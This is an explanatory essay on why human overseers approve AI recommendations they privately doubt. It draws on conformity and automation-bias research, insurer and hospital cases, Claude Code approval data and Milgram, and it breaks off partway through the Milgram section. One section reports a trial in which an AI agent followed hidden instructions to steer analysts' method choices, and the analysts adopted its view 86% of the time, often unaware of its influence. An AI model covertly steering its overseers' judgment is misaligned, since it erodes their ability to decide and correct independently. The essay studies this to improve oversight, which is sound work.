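# Why human overseers defer to AI recommendations they privately doubt

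## What does it mean to approve an AI output one doubts?

Many organisations that use AI to make decisions about people also employ a reviewer, or overseer, who checks the system's recommendations and has formal authority to approve, change or reject them. A claims assessor at a health insurer is a typical example. Software recommends that the insurer stop paying for a patient's stay in a nursing home. The assessor reads the file, thinks the patient cannot yet manage at home, and signs the refusal anyway.

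Psychologists have studied similar behaviour since the 1950s, and automation researchers since at least the early 1990s. Many of their studies record whether a person went along with an answer but not whether the person believed it. That omission matters a good deal for the assessor, who signs the form in the same way whether they have come to agree with the software's output or still think it is wrong.

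Organisations put a person in this position to reduce risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone monitors an AI system and intervenes when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer might take over when the system fails, catch its errors or, most ambitiously, work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An assessor's job is mostly catching errors, and it adds value only when the assessor and the software disagree. If the assessor approves everything, the insurer gets the same decisions the software would have made alone, but more slowly and with a person's signature on them. An assessor who spots a mistake and signs anyway has done the difficult part of the work, but the mistake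 still goes through.

### Four routes to one signature

Suppose the assessor has signed the refusal and it is wrong. The assessor may have first thought the patient needed more time, then seen the software's prediction and come to believe the patient can go home. The assessor may have signed without reading enough of the file to form a view. The assessor may have disagreed with the refusal throughout and approved it anyway. Or the assessor may have had no real power to reject it, because a manager reverses every rejection. An auditor who sees only the form cannot tell which of these happened, and the remedies have little in common. More time per file might help an assessor who did not read enough of it, but not one who read it, disagreed and signed anyway.

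Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described a company where several of these seem to have happened at once. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, used an algorithm to predict how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. Case managers ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or a denial, and a physician made the final decision. According to internal documents, the case managers' target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. The company applied the target to the total, so ten patients with 100 projected days between them could stay 101 days in total. Former case managers said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, and that most of their requests for extensions failed.

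A case manager who thought the date was wrong but recommended the denial to protect the numbers went along despite doubt. One who asked for the extension and was turned down had no power to refuse. There was apparently some incomplete review as well. A supervisor told staff that a physician who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". UnitedHealth disputes this account, saying that medical directors make adverse decisions based on Medicare's coverage criteria and that NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards employees for doing so.

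In a workplace like this, it is hard to tell whether overseers are unable to refuse an AI output or would only face consequences for refusing. Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it, and they warn of an illusion of human control where people carry responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A reasonable test is whether rejections take effect. If an assessor's rejection takes effect but leads to an unpleasant conversation with a manager, the assessor had real power, even though using it had personal consequences. If the rejection never takes effect, the assessor's reasons for approving are mostly irrelevant.

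### Not looking

The tendency to follow an automated aid without adequately using other available information is usually called automation bias. In 1998, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it by the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They can make these errors by acting on a wrong cue or by failing to act because no cue came. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier's group, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist recommended it, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

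Researchers have since broadened the term "automation bias". Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, apply it to people who favour a machine's recommendation over their own judgment even when better, contradictory information is available. They attribute the bias partly to limited attention and partly to how people make decisions. Their definition covers both people who never checked the contrary information and people who considered it but followed the machine anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first case "weak" automation bias and the second "strong". The distinction is useful, but the definition of the strong kind does not specify what people believed when they deferred.

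Recruitment provides a good example of the weak kind. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, gave each 44 résumés, and asked them to choose interview candidates purely on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had tested the same people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong. The first 12 résumés were practice, so only 32 counted. Some recruiters worked alone. Each of the others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and knew how accurate it was.

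Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on a résumé. Those with the 85%-accurate AI spent about the same or slightly less, and those with the 75%-accurate AI spent roughly 10 seconds more. Recruiters followed the more accurate AI in about 74% of cases and the less accurate one in about 53%.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a small model. Let a correct decision be worth 1 and let checking a résumé cost *C*, somewhere between 0 and ½. Checking always reveals the truth in the model, so a recruiter who checks ends up with 1 − *C*. A recruiter who does not check has only *P*, the probability that the candidate is good given the AI's score, and by backing the likelier answer is right with probability *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. Checking therefore pays only when

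*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*.

With *C* at 0.2, the recruiter opens the file when the AI's score leaves the candidate's chances between 20% and 80%, and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. A more accurate AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1 more often, so the recruiter checks less. The recruiter then misses some errors that they would have caught with a less accurate AI. A recruiter who skips the check has no view of the candidate apart from the AI's, and so has no private disagreement to suppress.

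The experiment supports the fall in effort better than it supports the paper's more striking claim, that the better AI made recruiters less accurate. The drop in accuracy appears on a ten-point scale that weights each decision by the recruiter's confidence, with a p-value of about .05. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the two groups got about 74% and 75%, which is no reliable difference. Copying the 85% AI every time would have scored about 85%, so these recruiters were still overruling it fairly often, and were wrong more often than right when they did. They also clicked on about as many sections of each résumé as everyone else, so "did not look" here means something like "looked for less time than the task deserved".

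### Evidence and expectations

The difference between an assessor who changed their mind and one who signed in doubt corresponds to an old distinction in social psychology. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separates two reasons for going along with other people. Under informational influence, a person takes someone else's answer as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect because meeting the expectation feels good and failing it feels bad. The two usually occur together, but Deutsch and Gerard point out that a person can also say things they disbelieve to match others, or accept an opponent's claim as true without wanting to agree.

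Deutsch and Gerard's experiment varied students' sense of obligation to a group while holding the evidence roughly constant. Students judged which of three lines matched a given line, after lamps on a panel displayed the answers of three supposed fellow participants. On two-thirds of the trials, those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students in separate cubicles made an average of 5.92 errors, out of a possible 24, in the direction of the false answers. Deutsch and Gerard then repeated the setup with other students, but told them that the four of them were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, although the prize was for accuracy. The lamps provided no more evidence than before, but the students felt more obliged to one another, and seven of the fifteen in the team condition mentioned an obligation to the group without prompting.

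Deutsch and Gerard doubted that a machine could exert this second kind of influence. They wrote that a person might well revise a judgment after an instrument gave a different reading, but one could hardly call that normative "except in the most indirect sense". Later research on robots and virtual agents broadly supports this view. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) summarises that research as showing that normative conformity to machines is generally weaker, though it can grow when a robot looks or behaves more like a person.

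For a claims assessor, the indirect sense probably matters most, because few people worry about offending software. The assessor's manager, however, may have bought the software, set targets by it and asked for a list of everyone who overrides it. The pressure then comes from people through the AI, and an assessor can yield to it while giving the software's answer no weight as evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that fits this description. Many respondents did not think risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour especially well, yet preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues decline to call this automation bias, which seems right, since these people had considered how well the tools worked and doubted them. Their behaviour also invites comparison with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments,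 where people continued with an act that many of them visibly disliked.

### Telling doubt from agreement

To find out whether a reviewer approved an AI's answer despite doubting it, an experimenter needs three records for each case: the reviewer's written private judgment before seeing the answer, a second one after seeing it, and the official decision. If the private judgment changes, the reviewer was persuaded. A reviewer who still believes the answer is probably wrong in the second private judgment, but officially approves it, has approved against their own judgment.

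In a hypothetical example, a reviewer's first private judgment goes against the AI in 60 cases. After seeing the AI's answers, the reviewer sincerely comes to agree in 25 and approves those. The reviewer still thinks the AI is wrong in the other 35, but approves 21 and overrides 14. The official record shows 46 approvals (25 + 21) out of 60 initial disagreements, a switching rate of 77%. The rate of approval against judgment is 21 out of 35, or 60%.

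Now remove the second private judgment. All that remains is 46 out of 60, and very different reviewers could have produced it:

| Reviewer | Initial disagreements | Persuaded | Still doubting | Approved while doubting | Switching rate | Approval against judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 60 | 25 | 35 | 21 | 77% | 60% |
| Open-minded and firm | 60 | 46 | 14 | 0 | 77% | 0% |
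| Unmoved and compliant | 60 | 0 | 60 | 46 | 77% | 77% |

In general, if *s* is the switching rate and *q* is the share of initial disagreements that end in sincere persuasion, the rate of approval against judgment is (*s* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). An experiment that records only the first judgment and the final decision can measure *s* but not *q*. Adding participants would only make the estimate of *s* more precise.

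The switching rate is nonetheless a standard measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found eight studies that used it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calculates it as in the example, using only cases where the user's first decision differed from the AI's. The rate is a good measure of how much advice changes decisions, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of belief or submission.

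Studies of experts can have the same gap. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI answer that contradicted their independent one. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. They read the 38 as misplaced trust, which would mean the AI had persuaded the experts. That is plausible, but comparing independent and assisted estimates cannot rule out that some experts gave way while still preferring their first number.

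Some recent experiments come closer to separating the two. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an AI assistant that argued it was too high. The study measured changes in their confidence in the experts separately from changes in their decision. However, confidence in the experts is only a stand-in for what participants believed about the budget.

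*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) did collect a more private answer after the advice. The study put moral dilemmas to 165 people, some of whom answered alone as a baseline. The rest answered aloud and then filled in an individual form. Some of them did this on a video call with six actors posing as fellow participants, four of whom always answered before them. Others first heard an answer from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. Spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time among people who faced the human majority, 2.6% with an AI that gave reasons, and 0.8% with an AI that gave only answers. Yet the AI with reasons shifted answers about as far from the baseline as the human majority did. A measure of conformity alone would have missed that the AI had apparently changed people's minds, while the human majority had mostly changed what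 people were willing to say in front of others. However, none of the participants worked for anyone who wanted them to agree with the AI, so the low figures are weak evidence about the insurer's assessor.

The three records do not show whether reviewers would ordinarily look at the case. Asking for a judgment before the AI's answer forces them to look, so a researcher interested in approval without looking has to log reading time or opened files under ordinary conditions. Whether rejections take effect also needs a separate check. Reviewers also have to believe that their private answers are private. Many of the students in Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous condition did not realise that nobody could identify them.

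Writing down the first judgment also changes what people do next. In the same 1955 study, some students wrote their own answer on an erasable pad before seeing the others' answers, and wiped it clean after each trial. Their average errors fell from 5.92 to 3.90, even though no one else would see what they had written. Students who wrote on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away averaged 1.37 errors. A reviewer who has just privately recorded a "no" is probably less likely to change their answer, so the three-step procedure may well understate how often people go along at work. Experimenters can estimate this effect by letting a random share of reviewers skip recording their first judgment and comparing how often the two groups approve.

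## Do reviewers really approve outputs they think are wrong?

Psychologists have known since the early 1950s that people sometimes give answers they believe are wrong. Solomon Asch showed this by seating students among people who unanimously gave obviously wrong answers to an easy question. We know much less about how often reviewers do the same with an AI's output. Few experiments record what participants privately think after seeing an AI's advice, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from tasks so easy that almost nobody could honestly get them wrong, and from staff who have described going along with software recommendations they disagreed with.

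### Asch's lines

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch reported on 123 male college students, each placed in a room with six to eight people who worked for Asch. Everyone looked at one card showing a single line and another showing three, then took turns saying aloud which of the three matched the single line. The student answered last or next to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. Students judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but students facing the group answered wrongly about 37% of the time on those 12 trials. About a quarter of the students who faced the group never went along with it.

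Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland, expecting to find that he had overstated the effect. They got an error rate of 33%, according to PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch’s classic conformity experiments* (2023). When they paid a second group for correct answers, errors fell to 25%. The payment was one Swiss franc per correct answer, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *Conformity*. The money gave students a reason to change their answers if they knew the group was wrong and were going along to avoid standing out, but not if they sincerely believed the group. Some of the unpaid students were therefore probably giving answers they did not believe, although the money may also have led people to look harder at the lines.

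Asch approached the same question by letting some students write their answers down while the rest of the group still called theirs out. Errors fell to 12.5%. If the written answers show what students believed, the earlier formula for approval against judgment gives a rough estimate of how often people announced an answer they still doubted. With a switching rate *s* of 0.37 and a persuaded share *q* of 0.125, it comes to

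(0.37 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.28.

So students the group had not persuaded still gave its answer about 28% of the time. This figure is approximate because some students wrote their answers while others spoke them, and the experimenter still read the written ones. Privacy made less difference in Deutsch and Gerard's later version, where students averaged 7.08 errors face to face and only slightly fewer in the cubicles, perhaps because many did not realise they were anonymous there.

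When Asch interviewed the students, they gave different reasons for agreeing with the group. A very few said they had seen the lines the way the group described them. Most of those who often yielded said they had decided that the group must be right and their own eyes wrong. Others said they had known the right answer throughout but went along so as not to seem different or inferior. The usual lesson from Asch, that people publicly accept answers "they privately know to be incorrect" (Save My Exams, 2026), fits only this last group. Students may have claimed self-doubt because it was easier to admit to a professor than saying something false out of embarrassment, and the low error rate when students answered in writing suggests that some did. Still, a majority of one's peers can produce both real self-doubt and insincere agreement, even on a very easy question.

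### Wrong AI advice on easy tasks

The closest equivalent with AI is a series of experiments by Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson. They borrowed Asch's main idea of using a task so easy that difficulty could not explain a wrong answer. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers, people paid to do small online jobs, classified simple images. The workers could do this perfectly without help. Some of them received recommendations from an AI, some of which were wrong.

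Substantial numbers of workers followed wrong recommendations from an algorithm. An earlier version of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), covers three studies with 1,085 workers and reports that they did so in 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks, depending on the study. Workers were also more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an algorithm than an identical one from a human. *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020), which reports an earlier set of experiments, found AI advice persuasive even compared with advice that workers thought came from a crowd.

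Like the claims assessor, a worker who labels an obvious picture wrongly might not have looked, might have been persuaded, or might have accepted the AI's answer despite knowing it was wrong. Liel and Zalmanson argue that earlier research focused on workers who defer to save effort or because they trust the AI, and overlooked those who know it is wrong but feel unable to contradict it. They attribute this deference to normative pressure, which they trace to the legitimacy of algorithms in workplaces and society.

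To test this, they asked workers how uncomfortable they felt about disagreeing with the AI, and then ran a mediation analysis. This kind of analysis splits the effect of one thing on another, *c*, into a part that runs through some third thing and a part that does not:

*c* = *c*′ + *ab*.

Here *a* is the effect of the AI's involvement on discomfort, *b* is the effect of discomfort on following the advice, and *c*′ is the remaining effect of the AI's involvement on following the advice. *c*′ would be zero if discomfort explained the whole effect, and *ab* would be zero if it explained none of it. Liel and Zalmanson found partial mediation, which means discomfort accounts for only some of the effect. This supports their claim that normative pressure exists but doesn't show that it is the main cause.

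The discomfort measure also doesn't distinguish fear of contradicting the AI from fear of being wrong. A worker who thinks the AI is wrong but dreads contradicting it would report discomfort, and so would one who suspects the AI is right and dreads making a mistake. The second worker is treating the AI's answer as evidence. Liel and Zalmanson measured discomfort but did not vary it experimentally, so something else could cause both the discomfort and the compliance. For instance, a worker with low confidence might feel uneasy about disagreeing and also follow advice more. They found that workers conformed less when they thought their decisions mattered more in real life, but this doesn't settle whether workers approve answers they think are wrong, since people also look more carefully when more is at stake.

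Even so, these studies probably offer the best experimental evidence that people approve AI outputs they think are wrong. Workers were unlikely to misjudge the pictures by honest mistake, and the link with discomfort is what one would expect if some of them were going along with advice they disbelieved. The studies also suggest an upper limit on how often this happens. Even in the study with the most conformity, workers followed wrong advice on only about a quarter of tasks, and some of those cases must have come from haste or real self-doubt.

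An algorithm had more influence than a person, which is a little surprising given the evidence that people feel less social pressure from machines. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people who heard an AI's answer almost never said one thing aloud and wrote another. One plausible reason for the difference is that crowd-workers have a client to please, while Venerina's participants had none. Liel and Zalmanson ran their early experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients can reject work and refuse to pay for it. A worker who sees a dog and an AI recommendation of "cat" may reasonably wonder which answer the client will mark as correct. A worker who then chose "cat" would be approving an answer against their own judgment, but they would be deferring to the client and using the AI's answer as a clue to what the client wants.

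People's motives are also unclear in a study by Ulrich Weger and colleagues, described in the Psychonomic Society's *People conform*. Participants saw recommendations from two computer algorithms, then chose between two job candidates on the basis of two competence scores. On nearly half of the 30 trials, both algorithms recommended the candidate with the lower scores. People often followed them, and did so more after playing an immersive video game as an avatar than after surfing the internet or watching someone else play. The game gave no information about how good the algorithms were. Weger and colleagues suggest that it may have made people want a kind of approval from computers, though they also consider the simpler explanation that people expect computers to get arithmetic right. The game might have strengthened that expectation too, and nobody asked participants privately which candidate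 they thought was better.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, a trial that seems at first to show far more deference than any of this. It tested the usual assumption that experts who give work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The participants were 50 professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what.

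The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it, and would expand it only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate the effect and then made a recommendation. Estimating the effect involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give large farms more weight. Each of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold, according to a Chinese news report on the trial (凤凰网, 2026, *现实版“思想钢印”！*).

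For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option as well as it honestly could, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

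Some of that agreement is chance, since an analyst who ignores the agent will still match it half the time. The paper also measures how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If analysts side with the agent 86% of the time whichever way the coin lands, they choose option A 86% of the time when the agent favours A and 14% of the time when it favours B. The difference is 72 percentage points, which matches the paper's estimate. Assuming nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin determined about 72% of the decisions. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the coin by chance.

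This is a very large effect, but most of it cannot be analysts approving outputs they thought were wrong, because most of them had not formed an opinion about how to weight the farms. According to KIberblick's German trade report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

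The more relevant cases are the 38, out of roughly 200 decisions, in which the analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its opinion. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, which the paper reports as a 53-point difference. According to 凤凰网, one analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent objected to two of the choices in it and gave its reasons. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

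Someone convinced by a good argument could have given that reply, but so could someone who was tired and didn't think the point worth a fight. Herdağdelen and colleagues allow for both, writing that their conclusions hold "whether they were persuaded or went along". Telling the two apart requires a reviewer's first judgment, their private judgment straight after the agent argued its case, and their final decision. The trial has the first judgment for a minority of decisions and the final decision for all of them, but it has no record of the private judgment.

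The analysts' own explanations do suggest persuasion. In a questionnaire they completed after the task, without access to their conversation with the agent, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent on every decision were about as confident in their recommendation as those who resisted at least once, averaging 71 and 73 on a 100-point scale. People who had approved something they doubted would probably have reported less confidence.

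However, the questionnaire asked people to justify their choices. Someone who gave in and then had to explain why would tend to use the best argument available, which was usually the agent's. People are also bad at reporting what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations to a similar degree, but the students admitted this while the estate agents mostly denied it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly concludes from Anthropic's trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. So analysts may not have been hiding anything when they left out the agent, and they may not have sincerely agreed with it when they repeated its arguments.

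Another reason not to treat the 60% as a rate of approval against judgment is that both options in each decision were defensible. An analyst might slightly prefer yield per hectare while thinking that yield per unit of cost would also be fine. If the agent prefers the second and the analyst agrees to use it, the analyst has given up a preference without approving anything they believe is wrong. People often do this with competent colleagues. A claims assessor who thinks a patient will fall and break a hip at home is in a different position, because the assessor believes one of the two decisions is a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that most research on overreliance assumes a right answer exists, and they deliberately studied decisions without one. Their trial is therefore good evidence about who decides when several answers are acceptable, but much weaker evidence about what people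 do when they think they have caught an error.

One of the trial's measures comes close to that situation. Once analysts had their estimate, they could compare it with the board's threshold, and some still recommended a policy that did not match their own number. The agent's preference appeared to make this more likely by 23 percentage points, but chance could easily have produced that result (p = .11). The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was also smaller and uncertain, at 17 points (p = .069). This roughly fits the idea that people defer less once they have a clear view of the answer, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a real effect. The agent still had plenty of influence by then. The four coin flips on methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

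The trial has other limits. It used only one task and synthetic data, the agent had instructions to take sides, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence on things that matter less to them. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another report on 凤凰网, none of experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, but 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences.

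The analysts also had some reason to trust the agent. Only three of the 50 made serious errors in method or code, compared with six of the 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI. Because those 11 selected themselves, the comparison is weak evidence of the agent's effect. Still, an analyst who has just watched the agent write working code might reasonably give weight to its opinion on statistical methods.

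### Staff who disagreed and complied

None of these participants had a job at stake. Some people whose jobs were at stake have said they followed software against their own judgment, and a few of their accounts are detailed enough to show how it happened.

The clearest example comes from Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, whom Lisa Bannon interviewed for the *Wall Street Journal* in 2023. An algorithm flagged one of Beebe's patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe, who had worked with cancer patients for 15 years, was sure the patient was not septic. The patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does. Hospital rules told nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She drew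 the patient's blood, and the alert turned out to be a false alarm.

By Beebe's account, this is a nearly pure case of approval against judgment. She had looked, she had a reason for her view, and the alert did not change her mind. But this is one nurse's testimony. She was also a union representative and gave it after she knew the result, and people tend to remember having been more certain than they were. Her choice was also more reasonable than it may sound. An unnecessary blood test has some cost and risk, but missing sepsis can kill a patient, so a nurse could think an alert was probably wrong and still think the test was worth doing.

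A survey that the union National Nurses United published the same year suggests that disagreement of this kind is fairly common. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said that a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it at all. The last group had no real power to refuse, so their compliance is weak evidence of deference. The survey asked whether nurses had been prompted, not what they then did, so it doesn't show how often even the other nurses acted against their own judgment. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, so it may well have reached nurses who were already unhappy with it.

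Amber Lynch gave similar testimony about NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary where case managers had to keep nursing-home stays close to an algorithm's projections. Lynch, a former case manager, told Ross and Herman that she had come to feel she was making money for the company instead of advocating for patients. She said the company fired her partly for missing the length-of-stay target. Former employees with a grievance are not a random sample of the staff, but their accounts agree with the internal documents about the target. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reported that managers in a laboratory experiment also paid smaller bonuses to people who didn't follow AI advice.

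The families of two patients who had died made broader claims about NaviHealth when they sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, on behalf of other patients as well. They alleged that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgment while knowing that it was usually wrong, since more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Even if that figure is right, the families also say in their complaint that very few patients appeal. Those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the error rate across all denials could be much lower. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

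In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's own policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the contract claim depends on whether they did. The judge made no finding about what happened to the patients or what the doctors and case managers privately believed.

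In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used company records to show that UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. The denial rate roughly doubled, but that doesn't show whether staff went along reluctantly, sincerely trusted the projections, or had no choice under new rules.

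Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are a useful contrast because researchers have studied both their decisions and what the screeners said about those decisions. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can approve an exception.

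*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) observed and interviewed these workers. Many doubted the score, which left out much of what they learned from callers, and they said organisational pressure was one of the influences on how much they relied on it. The county's records show that workers often disagreed with the tool, though the interviews alone might suggest another NaviHealth. Sally Ho and Garance Burke reported for the Associated Press in 2022 that, according to Carnegie Mellon University researchers, this happened about a third of the time.

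A technical fault allowed a more precise test, because it had caused the system to show screeners miscalculated scores for some calls without their knowing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners did. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They must have been using information from the call to judge the case for themselves, and then acting on that judgment. The study does not show that they overrode every score they doubted, but it does show that people can regularly overrule software they doubt, even in a workplace with organisational pressure and a required signature.

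### What a high approval rate leaves out

Accounts from individual workers are rare. Approval rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers doubted what they approved. For example, Claude Code by default asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. In a 2026 engineering post about a mode that automates some of these decisions, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the prompts.

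A user who approves 930 of 1,000 permission prompts has an approval rate of 93%, but that rate doesn't show how often they approved actions they thought were wrong. If they objected only to the 70 they rejected, they never approved against their judgment. If they objected to 200, they approved 130 of those despite their doubts, a rate of 65%. Calculating this rate requires knowing how many prompts the user objected to, which may be few for a coding agent. Most prompts are for routine actions that follow directly from the user's request, such as running the tests on code the user has just asked the agent to change, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of these.

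Approval rates can also be high because reviewers don't examine the outputs. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna disputed the report and said the system speeds up payment for routine tests. Nobody can read a patient's file and form a contrary opinion in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' near-total agreement with the software is almost no evidence that they privately doubted it.

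High override rates are just as hard to interpret, because they may reflect inattention rather than independent judgment. In a review of drug-safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, and clinicians who see enough irrelevant alerts may start to dismiss them without reading, paying no more attention than someone who approves everything.

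An approval rate can be misleading on its own, as data on Claude Code users shows. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so their higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean they had become complacent. At least some of them seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

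## Is this obedience of the kind Milgram studied?

When Melissa Beebe drew blood from a patient she was sure did not have sepsis, she was following a hospital rule that required nurses to act on the alert. Most people would call that obedience. The best-known research on obedience is the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962. Many people gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to, and many of them clearly hated doing it. Comparing them to a reviewer who signs something they think is wrong is only helpful if both comply for the same reasons, and psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's participants did.

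### The baseline experiment

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale University. They received $4.50 for coming, and the experimenter told them they could keep it whatever happened next. A 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter, and a mild-mannered accountant played a second volunteer. The participant and the accountant drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner", but both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that role.

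The learner sat strapped into a chair in the next room, with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher sat at a panel of 30 switches, rising in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. Labels on the panel ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher tried a 45-volt shock himself, the only real one in the experiment. He then tested the learner's memory of word pairs and pressed a switch for each wrong answer, moving up one each time. The learner got about three in four answers wrong. He made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and was silent after that. The experimenter told teachers to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

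If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted "prods", in a firm but polite voice. The first was simply "Please continue". With the second he said that the experiment required the teacher to go on, with the third that going on was essential, and with the fourth that the teacher had no choice. The sequence started over each time the teacher hesitated again. If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended.

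Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about 1% of participants to reach 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 participants who refused to continue, five stopped after the 300-volt shock, four after the next one, and the other five by 375 volts.

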